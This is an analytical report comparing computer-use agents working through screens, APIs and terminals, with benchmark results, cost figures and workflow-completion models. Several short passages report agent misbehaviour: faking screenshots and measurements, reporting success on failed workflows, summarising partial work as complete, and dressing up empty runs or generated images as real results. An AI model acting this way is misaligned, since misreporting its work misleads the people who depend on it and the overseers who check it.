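OpenAI compared the models released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on another test, Agents' Last Exam. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as over a thousand tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, which agents carry out in real software through both screens and terminals. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's score excludes nine tasks in which a fallback model was used.

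This result is better evidence of how well models do professional work in general than of how well they operate screens. Only 34% of the test's public tasks have graphical software as their main tool, so a model could gain five points without getting any better at using a GUI.

### Speed and cost

A computer-use agent is slow because it has to look, think and act repeatedly. In the June tests, the software also paused for three seconds after each action to let the screen update. Opus 4.7 took 318 single actions per workflow, so the pauses alone added about 16 minutes to each one.

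An agent can save time by sending several actions before it looks at the screen again. When Opus 4.8 did this, it looked an average of 103 times per workflow, down from 190, and completed slightly more workflows. But the screen may change between looks. In one workflow, a booking page has a moving pop-up, so a click planned a few seconds earlier can land on the wrong thing.

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that speed and cost are now a key barrier to wider use of agents, even though they have passed human scores on many standard tests. It also argues that claims about speed are difficult to compare because many of these tests are hard to reproduce. A model may look faster simply because it ran on a quicker virtual machine. To address this, the paper runs agents on four benchmarks using identical machines and a common interface, and varies the amount of reasoning,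 the software around the model and the delay before the computer responds.

OpenAI reports that in its simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per workflow, down from roughly 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person takes a median of about 96 minutes on the full set, so both models would be faster than people. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the person finishes the job and GPT-6 Astra often doesn't. Still, an agent can work overnight and on many workflows at once, and speed hardly matters for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as checking school districts' websites for tenders.

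Cost was a more serious obstacle in June. Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 for a workflow of about 1.6 hours, roughly the same as a worker paid $45 an hour. It completed only about one workflow in five, so each completed workflow cost about $350, excluding the cost of checking which ones had succeeded. The equivalent figure for Opus 4.7 was about $185. These figures are for the models at their highest reasoning settings, and prices have fallen since. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output tokens cost 20% less than those of the September model, and it uses fewer of them.

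### OpenAI's claims for its agents

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's best computer use model". Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company presented it as the start of an era in which people need never click or type again unless they want to. On this view, operating screens is a threshold because developers would no longer have to build an API integration for each application. The model could move between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does.

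There is good evidence that models can find the right item on a crowded professional screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal test of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, and the tasks are harder than ordinary use, so the percentages don't show how often these models would cause bad outcomes in an office.

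In June, *OSWorld 2.0* described agents as "still far from professional-level computer use". Its scores are out of date, since the best agents now complete about twice as many of the workflows, but its explanation of the failures has held up better. In October, OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) announced a project with Ironclad, which makes contract-management software, to explore how to train agents to understand a company's business rules, carry out work with many steps and verify that the result meets the original requirements. People new to a job have to learn the same things, even though they usually already know how to use a computer.

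## The same tasks through a screen and through an API

Premise N2 of the sceptical argument is that a GUI lets software do the same things at more services. Researchers can test the "same things" part by having some agents do a task through the screen and others do it through an API or a command line, then comparing how many succeed. If the screen agents regularly complete tasks that the others can't, even at services that have an API, that is evidence against N2.

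Testing an agent on the same tasks through a screen and through an API can mislead, because an agent that fails through the API may be bad at using APIs, or the API may have no function for the task. Much of the disagreement between published results comes from confusing these two causes.

### Half the tasks out of reach

The early results favoured APIs. Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, tested GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a map and a Reddit-like forum. An agent that browsed the pages completed 14.8% of the tasks, and an agent that called the sites' APIs completed 29.2%. One task was to count the changes a particular user had made to a software project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list, reached its limit of 15 steps and concluded there were none. The API agent got the answer with three lines of code.

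The API agent's score was low mainly because the APIs were incomplete. In a random sample of 100 tasks, Song and colleagues found that no agent could have completed 50 of them through the API alone. The agent solved 33 of the other 50. Its success rate is therefore the product of two numbers:

share solved = *k* × *r* = 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33

where *k* is the share of tasks for which the API has the necessary functions and *r* is the agent's success rate on those tasks. A better model raises *r*, but only someone who adds functions can raise *k*. The forum's API had 18 endpoints, and the agent completed 9.4% of the tasks there. After the researchers wrote 13 more, including one for voting on posts, the same agent completed 18.9%.

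A third agent, which could use both interfaces, completed 38.9% of the tasks. In one task, it deleted all the negative reviews of a pair of running shorts. The shop's API had no function for deleting reviews, and browsing alone took too many steps, so the agent found the product through the API and then opened the product's page to delete the reviews.

GPT-4o was poor at operating web pages, so these scores say little about current agents. The distinction between *k* and *r* has lasted better.

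### 729 tasks on company software

By April 2026 the strongest models did about equally well either way. Bechard and colleagues, whose iPad order was one task of many, set 330 tasks on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab and 207 on ERPNext, which companies use to manage orders, stock and accounts. Each model attempted the tasks as a web agent, as a terminal agent and as an MCP agent with a ready-made set of tools. A script then checked the platform's records or the agent's answer. These are the success rates and average costs per task:

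| Model | Web agent | Terminal agent | MCP agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

With 729 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 80% is about 1.5 percentage points. The web and terminal agents are therefore tied for every model except Gemini, which did better in the terminal.

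Smaller models did much worse in the browser than in the terminal. Gemma-4-31B completed 25.0% of the tasks as a web agent and 46.1% as a terminal agent, and Qwen-3.6-27B completed 34.8% and 54.5%. So the tie between web and terminal agents appears only once a model is good enough at operating web pages, which GPT-4o was not.

Bechard and colleagues work for ServiceNow, but they adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks that other researchers had built for web agents, rather than picking tasks that suit an API. The study is limited by the simplicity of its tasks and because most of the results come from one run per task, since a full pass through all the main combinations cost about $8,650, including $6,115 for the web agents. The checks also confirm only that the requested change happened and don't detect unintended changes. A separate audit found few unintended changes by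 terminal and MCP agents, but it didn't include the web agents.

### Why 83 tools were not enough

On ServiceNow, the MCP agents completed 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. Using the same platform API, the terminal agents completed 73.6% to 79.1%.

The MCP server's 83 tools lacked much of what the tasks required. The server had no tools for ordering from the catalogue, opening a particular page, reading a dashboard chart, acting as another user, or working with records of hardware and recurring problems. Tasks of these types made up 210 of the 330. On 12 tasks, an agent got around the gap by creating a script on the ServiceNow server and running it to obtain data that no tool would return. Bechard and colleagues point out that this is harder to audit than an ordinary request, so the narrow set of tools had not made the agent safer.

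Missing tools explain only part of the failure. On the 120 tasks for which a suitable tool existed, Opus 4.6 completed 30.0% as an MCP agent and 80.8% as a terminal agent. A tool for reporting a fault, for example, might accept only a handful of the dozens of fields that the API behind it accepts, so the agent can't finish a task that involves one of the others.

Having more tools doesn't help much either. GitLab's MCP server had 81, almost as many as ServiceNow's, and the agents completed 45% to 49% of the tasks there. ERPNext's had only seven, but the agents completed 56% to 69% of the tasks because those tools could create, read and update records of any type.

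Lacking a terminal wasn't the problem either. The agent with one general tool for API requests and no terminal completed 79.2% of all 729 tasks at $0.25 each with Opus 4.6, and 73.5% at $0.15 each with Sonnet 4.6.

Whether a service has an API, or even an MCP server, is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular job there.

### Tasks that are easier in a browser

The overall tie between web and terminal agents hides large differences between types of task. Bechard and colleagues divided the tasks into 18 categories and found a statistically significant difference in seven. Terminal agents did better in four and web agents in three. Some of the categories, averaged over the four models in the table above, were:

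| Type of task | Number of tasks | Web agents | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating records through forms (ServiceNow) | 50 | 67.0% | 89.0% |
| Ordering from the catalogue (ServiceNow) | 90 | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Creating several linked documents (ERPNext) | 25 | 57.0% | 71.0% |
| Reading dashboard charts (ServiceNow) | 40 | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Social actions such as following a user (GitLab) | 49 | 81.0% | 71.1% |
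| Acting as another user (ServiceNow) | 10 | 95.0% | 0.0% |

Acting as another user, which ServiceNow calls impersonation, is the most extreme case. On screen, an administrator opens the user menu and picks a name. The terminal agents found an endpoint that seemed to do the same, but it returned a success code without changing anything. ServiceNow tracks impersonation through cookies, small pieces of data stored in the browser, so an agent would have to capture the cookies and send them with each later request. None of the agents worked this out.

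Reading charts was hard for both web and terminal agents, and the difference between them isn't significant. A web agent can read a figure off the screen, while a terminal agent has to fetch the underlying records and recalculate it, and may round it differently.

Both cases count only weakly against N2, because a sufficiently sophisticated program could handle the cookies and the API provides the records behind a chart. The gap in the API for Flow Designer is a better counterexample, but none of the 729 tasks involves it.

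With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. An agent that had both interfaces and always chose the right one would have completed 89.1% of the tasks, more than 15 points above either agent. That figure probably overstates the benefit of choosing well. An agent's results vary between runs, so taking the better of two attempts would raise the score even if both used the same interface.

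Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from having both the browser and the terminal. It completed 72.0% of all tasks at $1.94 each, compared with 72.7% at $0.56 with only the terminal. On ServiceNow, it made 82% of its tool calls in the browser, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for data. It could take 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list, which can be done with a few API calls. Opus 4.6 chose between the two interfaces better and completed 81.4% of tasks, slightly more than with either alone, at $2.22 each.

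### Desktop programs with a fixed set of commands

Agents did better through graphical interfaces in an experiment on desktop software. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared graphical and command-line interfaces on 440 matched tasks in 18 programs, including the audio editor Audacity, the spreadsheet program Calc and the web browser Chrome. For each task, agents using either interface received the same instruction, started from the same state and had to satisfy the same checking script. The instruction described the result without hinting at menus or commands.

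The GUI agents could only look at the screen, click and type. The command-line agents could make changes only through the tools of CLI-Anything, which Yang and colleagues designed to give desktop programs a command line. They could use other commands to gather information, but not to edit a file directly or write a script to do the task.

The best GUI agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. Those two agents used different models, however. Matching the models makes the gap much wider:

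| Model | Through the GUI | Through the commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

The commands were again the main problem. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failures of the best command-line agent and attributed 93.8% to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. In one task, the agent had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. GUI agents created a label track, typed the titles and saved the project. The command-line agents had no reliable way to create the labels and often left the project unchanged.

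When the right commands existed, the command-line agents could do better than the GUI agents. Another task was to draw a four-page diagram with named boxes and some connections between them. The command-line agents created each page and box directly. The GUI agents had to place everything manually and ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

To estimate how much the missing commands mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare the tools with the checking scripts. The existing commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. GPT-5.5 then repaired and extended the tools until they could satisfy every check, and the command-line agent passed 69.3% of the tasks when it attempted them again.

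That figure is an upper bound on what better tools would have done for this agent, because whoever repaired the tools had seen the marking scheme. A developer who writes commands for a real program doesn't know which tasks people will use it for, so some of the necessary commands will be missing. A stronger model might do better with the same tools, so the figure isn't an upper bound for command-line agents in general.

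Even with the added commands, the agent failed about three tasks in ten. Its success rate stayed at 35.3% in Chrome, far below the best GUI agent's 88.2%, and fell from 47.2% to 41.7% in spreadsheets. The agent evidently didn't always know which commands to combine, even when it had one for each step.

The GUI agents failed for different reasons. In most of 80 failures by the best one, the main cause was that it carried out a sequence of steps wrongly or didn't finish it. In the rest, the main cause was that it couldn't find a control. Telling GPT-5.4 which menus to open and what to click barely raised its pass rate on 176 tasks, from 59.7% to 60.2%, though it finished about a fifth faster.

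The ban on scripts and direct edits makes this a clean comparison of two interfaces, but an unusual one, because an agent at work would be free to edit the diagram's file directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), the command-line agent could use ordinary commands and Python scripts as well as the CLI-Anything tools. On 343 tasks suited to both interfaces, the GUI agents still passed more often, with GPT-5.4 at 75.2%. This result makes the ban less likely to explain the whole gap, though it isn't independent confirmation, since Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from the same collection.

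### Coding agents on tests made for screens

Another way to compare the interfaces is to give coding agents a test designed for GUI agents. *Towards Universal Digital Agents*, a blog post from May 2026, did this with OSWorld-Verified. Codex and Claude Code ran inside the test machine and received each task as written, with no special instructions for controlling the screen.

| Model | Screen agent | Coding agent | Coding agent after an audit |
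|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

Even by the unaudited scores, coding agents can do about half of a test meant to measure GUI skill, which fits Epoch AI's finding that code can replace much of the clicking. The audit raised their scores by about 18 points, leaving them seven to ten points behind the screen agents. The post gives no audited scores for the screen agents, which might also gain from an audit, so the real gap may be larger.

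*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) found that an agent that couldn't see the screen was about as accurate on OSWorld as the same model working by sight, and needed about half as many steps. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found similar results on phones. Agents limited to a command line were competitive with leading GUI agents on two standard sets of Android tasks, again in far fewer steps. Their lead was larger on 45 further types of task, but the researchers had designed those to suit a command line.

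All these agents controlled the computer or phone on which the program ran, so they could read its files and change its settings. This gave them a great advantage over someone visiting a website, such as a bank's customer, who can't do that on the bank's server.

Li and colleagues also built 114 tasks that require both a GUI and a command line. In one, the agent must play a computer game until it finds a fault in how an object moves, then correct the game's code. In another, it must notice a burst of errors on a monitoring dashboard, edit a configuration file and return to the dashboard to check whether the errors have stopped. Agents with only a GUI completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and agents with only a command line at most 3.5%. The best agent with both completed 41.2%.

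These numbers overstate how much the interfaces differ. Li and colleagues accepted a task only if neither interface was enough on its own, so the low scores with one interface were partly a result of how they chose the tasks. The GUI-only agents also failed because screenshots filled up the model's memory before they finished, which better software around the model might prevent. The test shows that some ordinary technical work has steps that require seeing the screen and others that require code, but it can't show how common such work is.

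Some agents tried to avoid looking at the screen by faking screenshots and measurements. The graders gave no credit for any attempt with clear signs of such a shortcut. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when graders looked only at the final result, but 33.3% when they also examined how it had done them.

### The same functions on both sides

In most of these experiments, agents could do things through one interface that they couldn't do through the other. Aggarwal and Welleck avoided this in November 2026 by building both interfaces themselves. Their four tasks were "embodied", meaning they involved perceiving a physical space or acting in it. In one, the agent moves through a simulated building to a place that someone has described. In another, it asks a guide for directions as it goes. In the third, it marks the part of a scanned room that a person would touch, such as a drawer handle,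 and in the fourth, it picks out moving objects in a video.

The researchers wrote software for each task with buttons for moving, selecting and so on, and offered the same operations as text commands. Each comparison used the same Gemini Flash model and the same task inputs. The scores, out of 100, measure something different in each row:

| Task | API | GUI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a described place | 83.9 | 85.2 |
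| Finding a place with a guide's help | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking part of a scanned room | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Picking out objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The two interfaces differ by at most four points, and each scores higher in two comparisons. In the earlier formula, *k* was the same for both, so only *r* could differ, and it hardly did. This is the most direct evidence that a capable model does nearly as well by clicking as by using an API.

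This result comes from unusual conditions, though. Aggarwal and Welleck ran the comparison on only part of each competition's tasks and give no margins of error. They also designed the screens for an agent to use, so the layout didn't change partway through a task and no advertisements covered the buttons. A task about recognising a drawer handle is also very different from filling in a tax form.

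In addition to this table, Aggarwal and Welleck cite ApprenticeBench to support their broader claim that the strongest agents now do at least as well through GUIs as through APIs. NeoCognition published that test on its own blog in 2026. Aggarwal and Welleck don't give its scores or describe its tasks, so the citation adds little to their own four comparisons. They also cite their earlier work, in which the gap narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next. This agrees with the difference between small and large models on the company software.

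### The price of looking

Working through a screen is still more expensive. For Opus 4.6 on the company software, the cost per success (the average cost of a task divided by the success rate) was $4.97 for the web agent, $1.55 for the terminal agent and $0.32 for the agent with one general API tool. In all but one of Bechard and colleagues' 18 categories, the web agents used 1.5 to 20.8 times as many tokens as the terminal agents, because they had to take in a large description of the page, and sometimes a screenshot, at each step.

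Terminal agents also became cheaper to run when they could keep notes from one task to the next. With notes, Sonnet 4.6's average cost on ServiceNow fell from $0.78 to $0.44. The notes mostly recorded pitfalls, such as which label on the screen corresponds to which field in the API.

The most quoted ratio is larger and comes from Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, which compares two agents on one task in a mock-up of a shop's internal system. Each had to find a customer named Smith, approve that customer's pending reviews and mark an order as delivered. Using Claude Sonnet, the API agent needed 8 calls, about 12,000 input tokens and 20 seconds. The screen agent needed an average of 53 steps, about 551,000 tokens and 17 minutes.

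The screen agent had also failed at first. It approved one of the four reviews and stopped, because the others were further down the page and it didn't scroll. The API's reply contained all four. The screen agent succeeded only after Reflex gave it a 14-step walkthrough.

Reflex sells a tool that generates APIs, and it ran the screen agent three times and the API agent five times. It also grouped the API into a few tools with names like `update_order`, so the agent didn't have to look for the right endpoint. The direction of the result is believable, but it isn't good evidence that 45 is a typical ratio. On the company software, the web agents cost 2.3 to 7.7 times as much per task as the terminal agents, depending on the model.

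Agents on OSWorld 2.0 looked at the screen less often by sending several actions at once, so Reflex goes too far in arguing that the interface determines the number of steps and that better models will only make each step cheaper. The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of interface. GPT-5.4 cost 43 cents per task in the browser, while Opus 4.6 cost $1.22 in the terminal, and their success rates were about five points apart.

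The comparison of running costs also leaves out the cost of building an API, which can take years to recover under the break-even formula. Reflex itself recommends screen agents for software the user doesn't control.

### Interchangeable where both exist

Strong models now succeed at short tasks about as often through a GUI as through a complete API. The similar success rates support the part of N2 about doing the same things. Using the GUI usually costs more and takes longer, and on a few tasks one interface works much better than the other. When API agents did much worse than GUI agents, they usually lacked a function they needed, and their results improved when researchers supplied it.

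The evidence doesn't cover long workflows. Most of these tasks take minutes. Those in *WeaveBench* are longer, but they were designed to require more than one interface. An agent working through a screen might match its API score on a single order and still fall behind over 300 clicks, where it has many more chances to misread a page.

None of the experiments can test the rest of N2, about reaching more services, because a comparison needs two working interfaces. Bechard and colleagues chose three platforms with extensive APIs. Zhou and colleagues included only programs for which CLI-Anything tools existed, then removed tasks that made sense through only one interface. Song and colleagues came closest to testing a service without an API, because their forum's API was incomplete. But they were running their own copy of the site, so they could write the missing endpoints.

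At a service with no API, *k* is zero, so the API agent completes nothing however good the model is. A GUI agent's score on ServiceNow or GitLab is an uncertain guide to how much it would complete at such a service. Those products are widely used and probably appear often in models' training data, and the test copies had no CAPTCHAs. A school district's purchasing page may be much harder to use, and an experiment like these would have no API results for it.

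## When wider coverage completes a workflow

In most of these comparisons, an agent had one task on one system. Office work often passes through several systems, and an order is of little use until the last one has accepted it. An agent that gains access to a few more services might therefore finish many more whole jobs. This bears on premise N3, that more of the same is not a change in kind. It also bears on T1, that acting independently means using services nobody integrated in advance, because an agent that gets stuck at one such service has to wait for a person.

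### Five steps in a row

Suppose a workflow has *n* steps, each on a different service, and an agent can operate a share *c* of services. If a missing API at one step doesn't change the odds of one at another, the agent can finish a share *c*ⁿ of workflows without a person. If APIs cover 80% of steps and GUI skill raises coverage to 98%, the share of five-step workflows the agent can finish rises from 0.80⁵, or 33%, to 0.98⁵, or 90%. An 18-percentage-point increase in coverage therefore raises the share of finished workflows by more than 57 points.

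Both coverage figures are illustrative, and agents also make mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of API steps right but only 90% of screen steps, its chance of completing any one step is 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 with APIs alone. With the screen as well, it is 0.792 + 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.954. Over five steps, these become 31% and 79%. The effect depends heavily on the length of the workflow:

| Steps | APIs only, no errors | APIs and screen, no errors | APIs only, with errors | APIs and screen, with errors |
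|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 79% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 31% | 79% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% | 10% | 62% |
| 20 | 1% | 67% | 1% | 39% |

The share of finished workflows rises faster as coverage grows, but it never jumps in the strict sense. At 80% coverage, one more point of coverage raises that share by about two points, and at 97% it raises it by more than four. As with the five-digit sums, counting steps instead of whole workflows gives a much gentler rise, from 80% to 98%. But a single company's coverage can change overnight when the company gives work it had automated only through APIs to an agent that can also operate GUIs.

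### Workflows that finish with a mistake

A missing API and a mistaken click have different consequences. When an agent can't use a service, it stops, and someone notices. When it misreads a screen, it may carry on. Suppose an agent never notices its own errors. Under the same assumptions as before, 100 five-step workflows would end like this:

| Agent uses | Finished correctly | Finished with an error | Stopped |
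|---|---|---|---|
| APIs only | 31 | 2 | 67 |
| APIs and screen | 79 | 11 | 10 |

GUI skill more than doubles the number of correct results but also produces over five times as many wrong ones. The assumption that agents miss their own errors is only slightly too pessimistic. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers a test of complete workflows across several business applications. In one analysis, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Some agents processed part of a list and then summarised the work as if they had done all of it.

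Serafini and colleagues describe an agent that copies payment terms from a contract into a company's accounts and reads "net 60", meaning payment within 60 days, as "net 30". The record looks plausible, so nobody would catch the error by looking at it before a wrong invoice goes out. Automation can still save labour when a person has to review every output, because checking a form usually takes less time than filling it in. Serafini and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that it saves none, but the company in the table would have to check 90 finished workflows to find 11 bad ones.

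### When the missing APIs cluster

The large gain depends on missing APIs being scattered at random. If 80% of workflows instead run entirely on services with APIs and the other 20% run entirely on services without them, an agent limited to APIs finishes 80% of workflows. If GUI skill opens up 18 of the remaining 20 points, the agent finishes 98%, so the gain equals the 18 points of extra coverage. With the same error rates as before, completion rises from 76% to 87%, or about 11 points. If half of all workflows follow this pattern and the other half have randomly scattered gaps, the gain without errors is about 38 points.

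Real work probably contains both patterns. British case workers retype Pension Credit applications into several old systems in the same department, so the missing connections cluster. In American health care they look more scattered. In CAQH's figures for 2025, nearly all claims and coverage checks were fully electronic, but only 40% of requests for approval before treatment were. If those shares hold for treatments that need all three, the paperwork for at most 40% of them can be handled electronically from start to finish, no matter how many claims and coverage checks are electronic.

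T1 therefore holds for some work but is too strong as a general definition of acting independently. If missing APIs are scattered, an agent that uses only prepared services must hand two-thirds of five-step workflows to a person, and it would be odd to call it independent. But the same agent can complete four-fifths of workflows alone if the missing APIs are clustered.

### Kremer's O-ring model

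Economists have a standard model of work in which every step must succeed. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Michael Kremer took the name for *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which treats production as a series of tasks. Each task has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and output depends on the product of them all. Leaving out capital and the number of workers, output is

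*y* = *A* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *A* is the value of flawless work. The workflow calculation is a version of this model in which *q* is the agent's chance of completing a step.

Because the qualities multiply, output is zero if any task has a quality of zero, and improving one task raises output more when the others are already good. In a workflow of five tasks, raising the quality of the last from 0.5 to 0.9 increases output by 0.38*A* if the other four are at 0.99, but by only 0.10*A* if they are at 0.7. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay.

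The model provides a good argument for a threshold. GUI skill is worth most to an agent that already does everything else well, so it could matter far more in 2026 than it would have for the weaker models of 2023. But the same argument applies to any missing step, and many of those steps don't happen on a screen. Serafini and colleagues describe an agent that submits a claim through an insurer's portal and sees the word "received". Two days later, an adjuster phones the office to confirm a policy number. A person would sort this out in thirty seconds, but the agent never learns of the call, and the claim stalls.

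Broader research on automation uses the same idea. David Autor, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), argued that automating some steps makes the people who do the remaining steps more valuable. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), argued that the growth of a whole economy may likewise depend less on what machines do well than on essential work that is hard to improve.

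But Kremer's formula understates the value of partial coverage when a person can fill the gap. Suppose each step takes a clerk 10 minutes, and picking up a workflow that an agent has left unfinished takes another 15. By hand, 100 five-step workflows take 83 hours. With an agent that covers 80% of steps, scattered at random, the clerk does the 100 missing steps and picks up 67 workflows, which takes about 33 hours. At 98% coverage, the clerk needs about 4 hours. APIs therefore save 50 hours and GUI skill saves another 29, which is valuable but less dramatic than the rise from 33% to 90% in the share of workflows the agent completes alone.

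Until the last manual step is automated, the company has to keep someone who knows the process, has a login and is available when the agent stops. So it can't offer the service at night or handle ten times as many cases at short notice. For a company that wants to do those things, automating that step may be worth much more than the minutes it saves.

### Whole projects and professional software

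If operating graphical interfaces were still the main obstacle to completing a workflow, agents should fail mostly when they operate software. Three tests of professional work give some evidence, although none was designed to separate interface failures from failures of judgement.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, built tasks from projects that professionals had already completed. They sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and found that it had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach in about three-quarters of cases. They conclude that lack of specialist knowledge holds agents back more than difficulty in carrying out the work. Their published examples from this agent, which are too few to be representative, show what such failures look like:

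| Task | Score out of 1 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate plastic flowing into a mould | 0.48 | Set up the right program but estimated some results instead of reading them from the finished simulation |
| Animate a singer to match a video | 0.43 | Made about 4 seconds of damped movement instead of 13.6 seconds |
| Choose the better of two readers' marks on nine chest X-rays | 0.33 | Studied only a few images closely and used rules of thumb for the rest |
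| Replace the green screen behind a bird | 0 | Misunderstood what the reference picture required |
| Transcribe orchestral music | 0 | Exported a music file but apparently not the printed score or screenshot |

In at least four of the five, the agent could work the program well enough but did the wrong thing with it or didn't check the result. The best agent in the June results, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of all the public tasks and 23.3% of those that an agent without a graphical desktop could attempt. If GUIs were the main difficulty, it should have done much better on the second group. The groups overlap and differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

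One objection is that some apparent failures of judgement may be interface failures. Even on tasks meant for graphical software, agents usually wrote scripts instead of opening it. Sun and colleagues attribute this to missing specialist knowledge, but for a mould designer, part of knowing the trade is knowing the program's menus. An agent more familiar with the program might have chosen a better approach.

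Results have improved quickly since June. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on the latest version of the test, which has 122 tasks. Gemini passed 45.9% of them and scored 77.4% with partial credit, while GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% and scored 73.1%. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra on this test, which matches neither number, so the company probably used a different version or setup. Snorkel AI also lists results for MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets. An agent can write a spreadsheet entirely in code, but the best one passed only 15.8% of the tasks.

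The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole commissions. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, represent more than 6,000 hours of paid work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's for the same brief, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. When the index appeared, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six projects (Mazeika 2025, *Remote Labor Index*).

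The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate by mid-2026 was 15.8%, or 38 projects, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Each agent had a desktop with over 30 professional applications, a tool for controlling the screen and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out.

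Fable 5 nearly doubled Opus 4.8's rate but scored less than three points higher on the short desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified, so basic GUI skill can't explain much of the difference in rates. Fable 5's larger budget may explain some of it. It had $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, and although its tokens cost more, the same work wouldn't necessarily cost three times as much. Fable 5 also did much better on long desktop workflows, which test planning and checking as well as clicking.

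The Center for AI Safety nevertheless regards computer use as a weak point. It built an AI judge that was supposed to open each project in the right program and inspect it as a client would. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. The Center attributes the gap to the AI judge's difficulty operating professional software, which it says is still agents' weakest skill. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to inspect the 3D model itself to catch this. GUI skill therefore also matters for checking work, and an agent that lacks it can easily appear to have poor judgement.

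The index can also be used to test the workflow calculation. If every step carried an independent risk of failure, agents should fail more often on projects that took professionals longer. But the success rate didn't fall with project length, and if anything rose slightly. Agents couldn't do some jobs that professionals finish quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that took professionals a long time. This looks more like the clustered pattern, in which an agent either can do nearly all of a job or fails for a reason that affects all of it. This evidence is weak because agents succeeded so rarely and because hours are an imperfect measure of the number of steps. On OSWorld 2.0, agents did much worse on longer workflows.

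### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI had six models each attempt 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt without help. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points on which Epoch AI would judge an employee.

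Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call a score of 65% a failure because a manager would have sent back every one of these pieces of work. The faults are mostly errors of judgement. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the empty runs as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read, despite having many examples of the house style.

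The next generation of models did better, but still fell short of the standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused old ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

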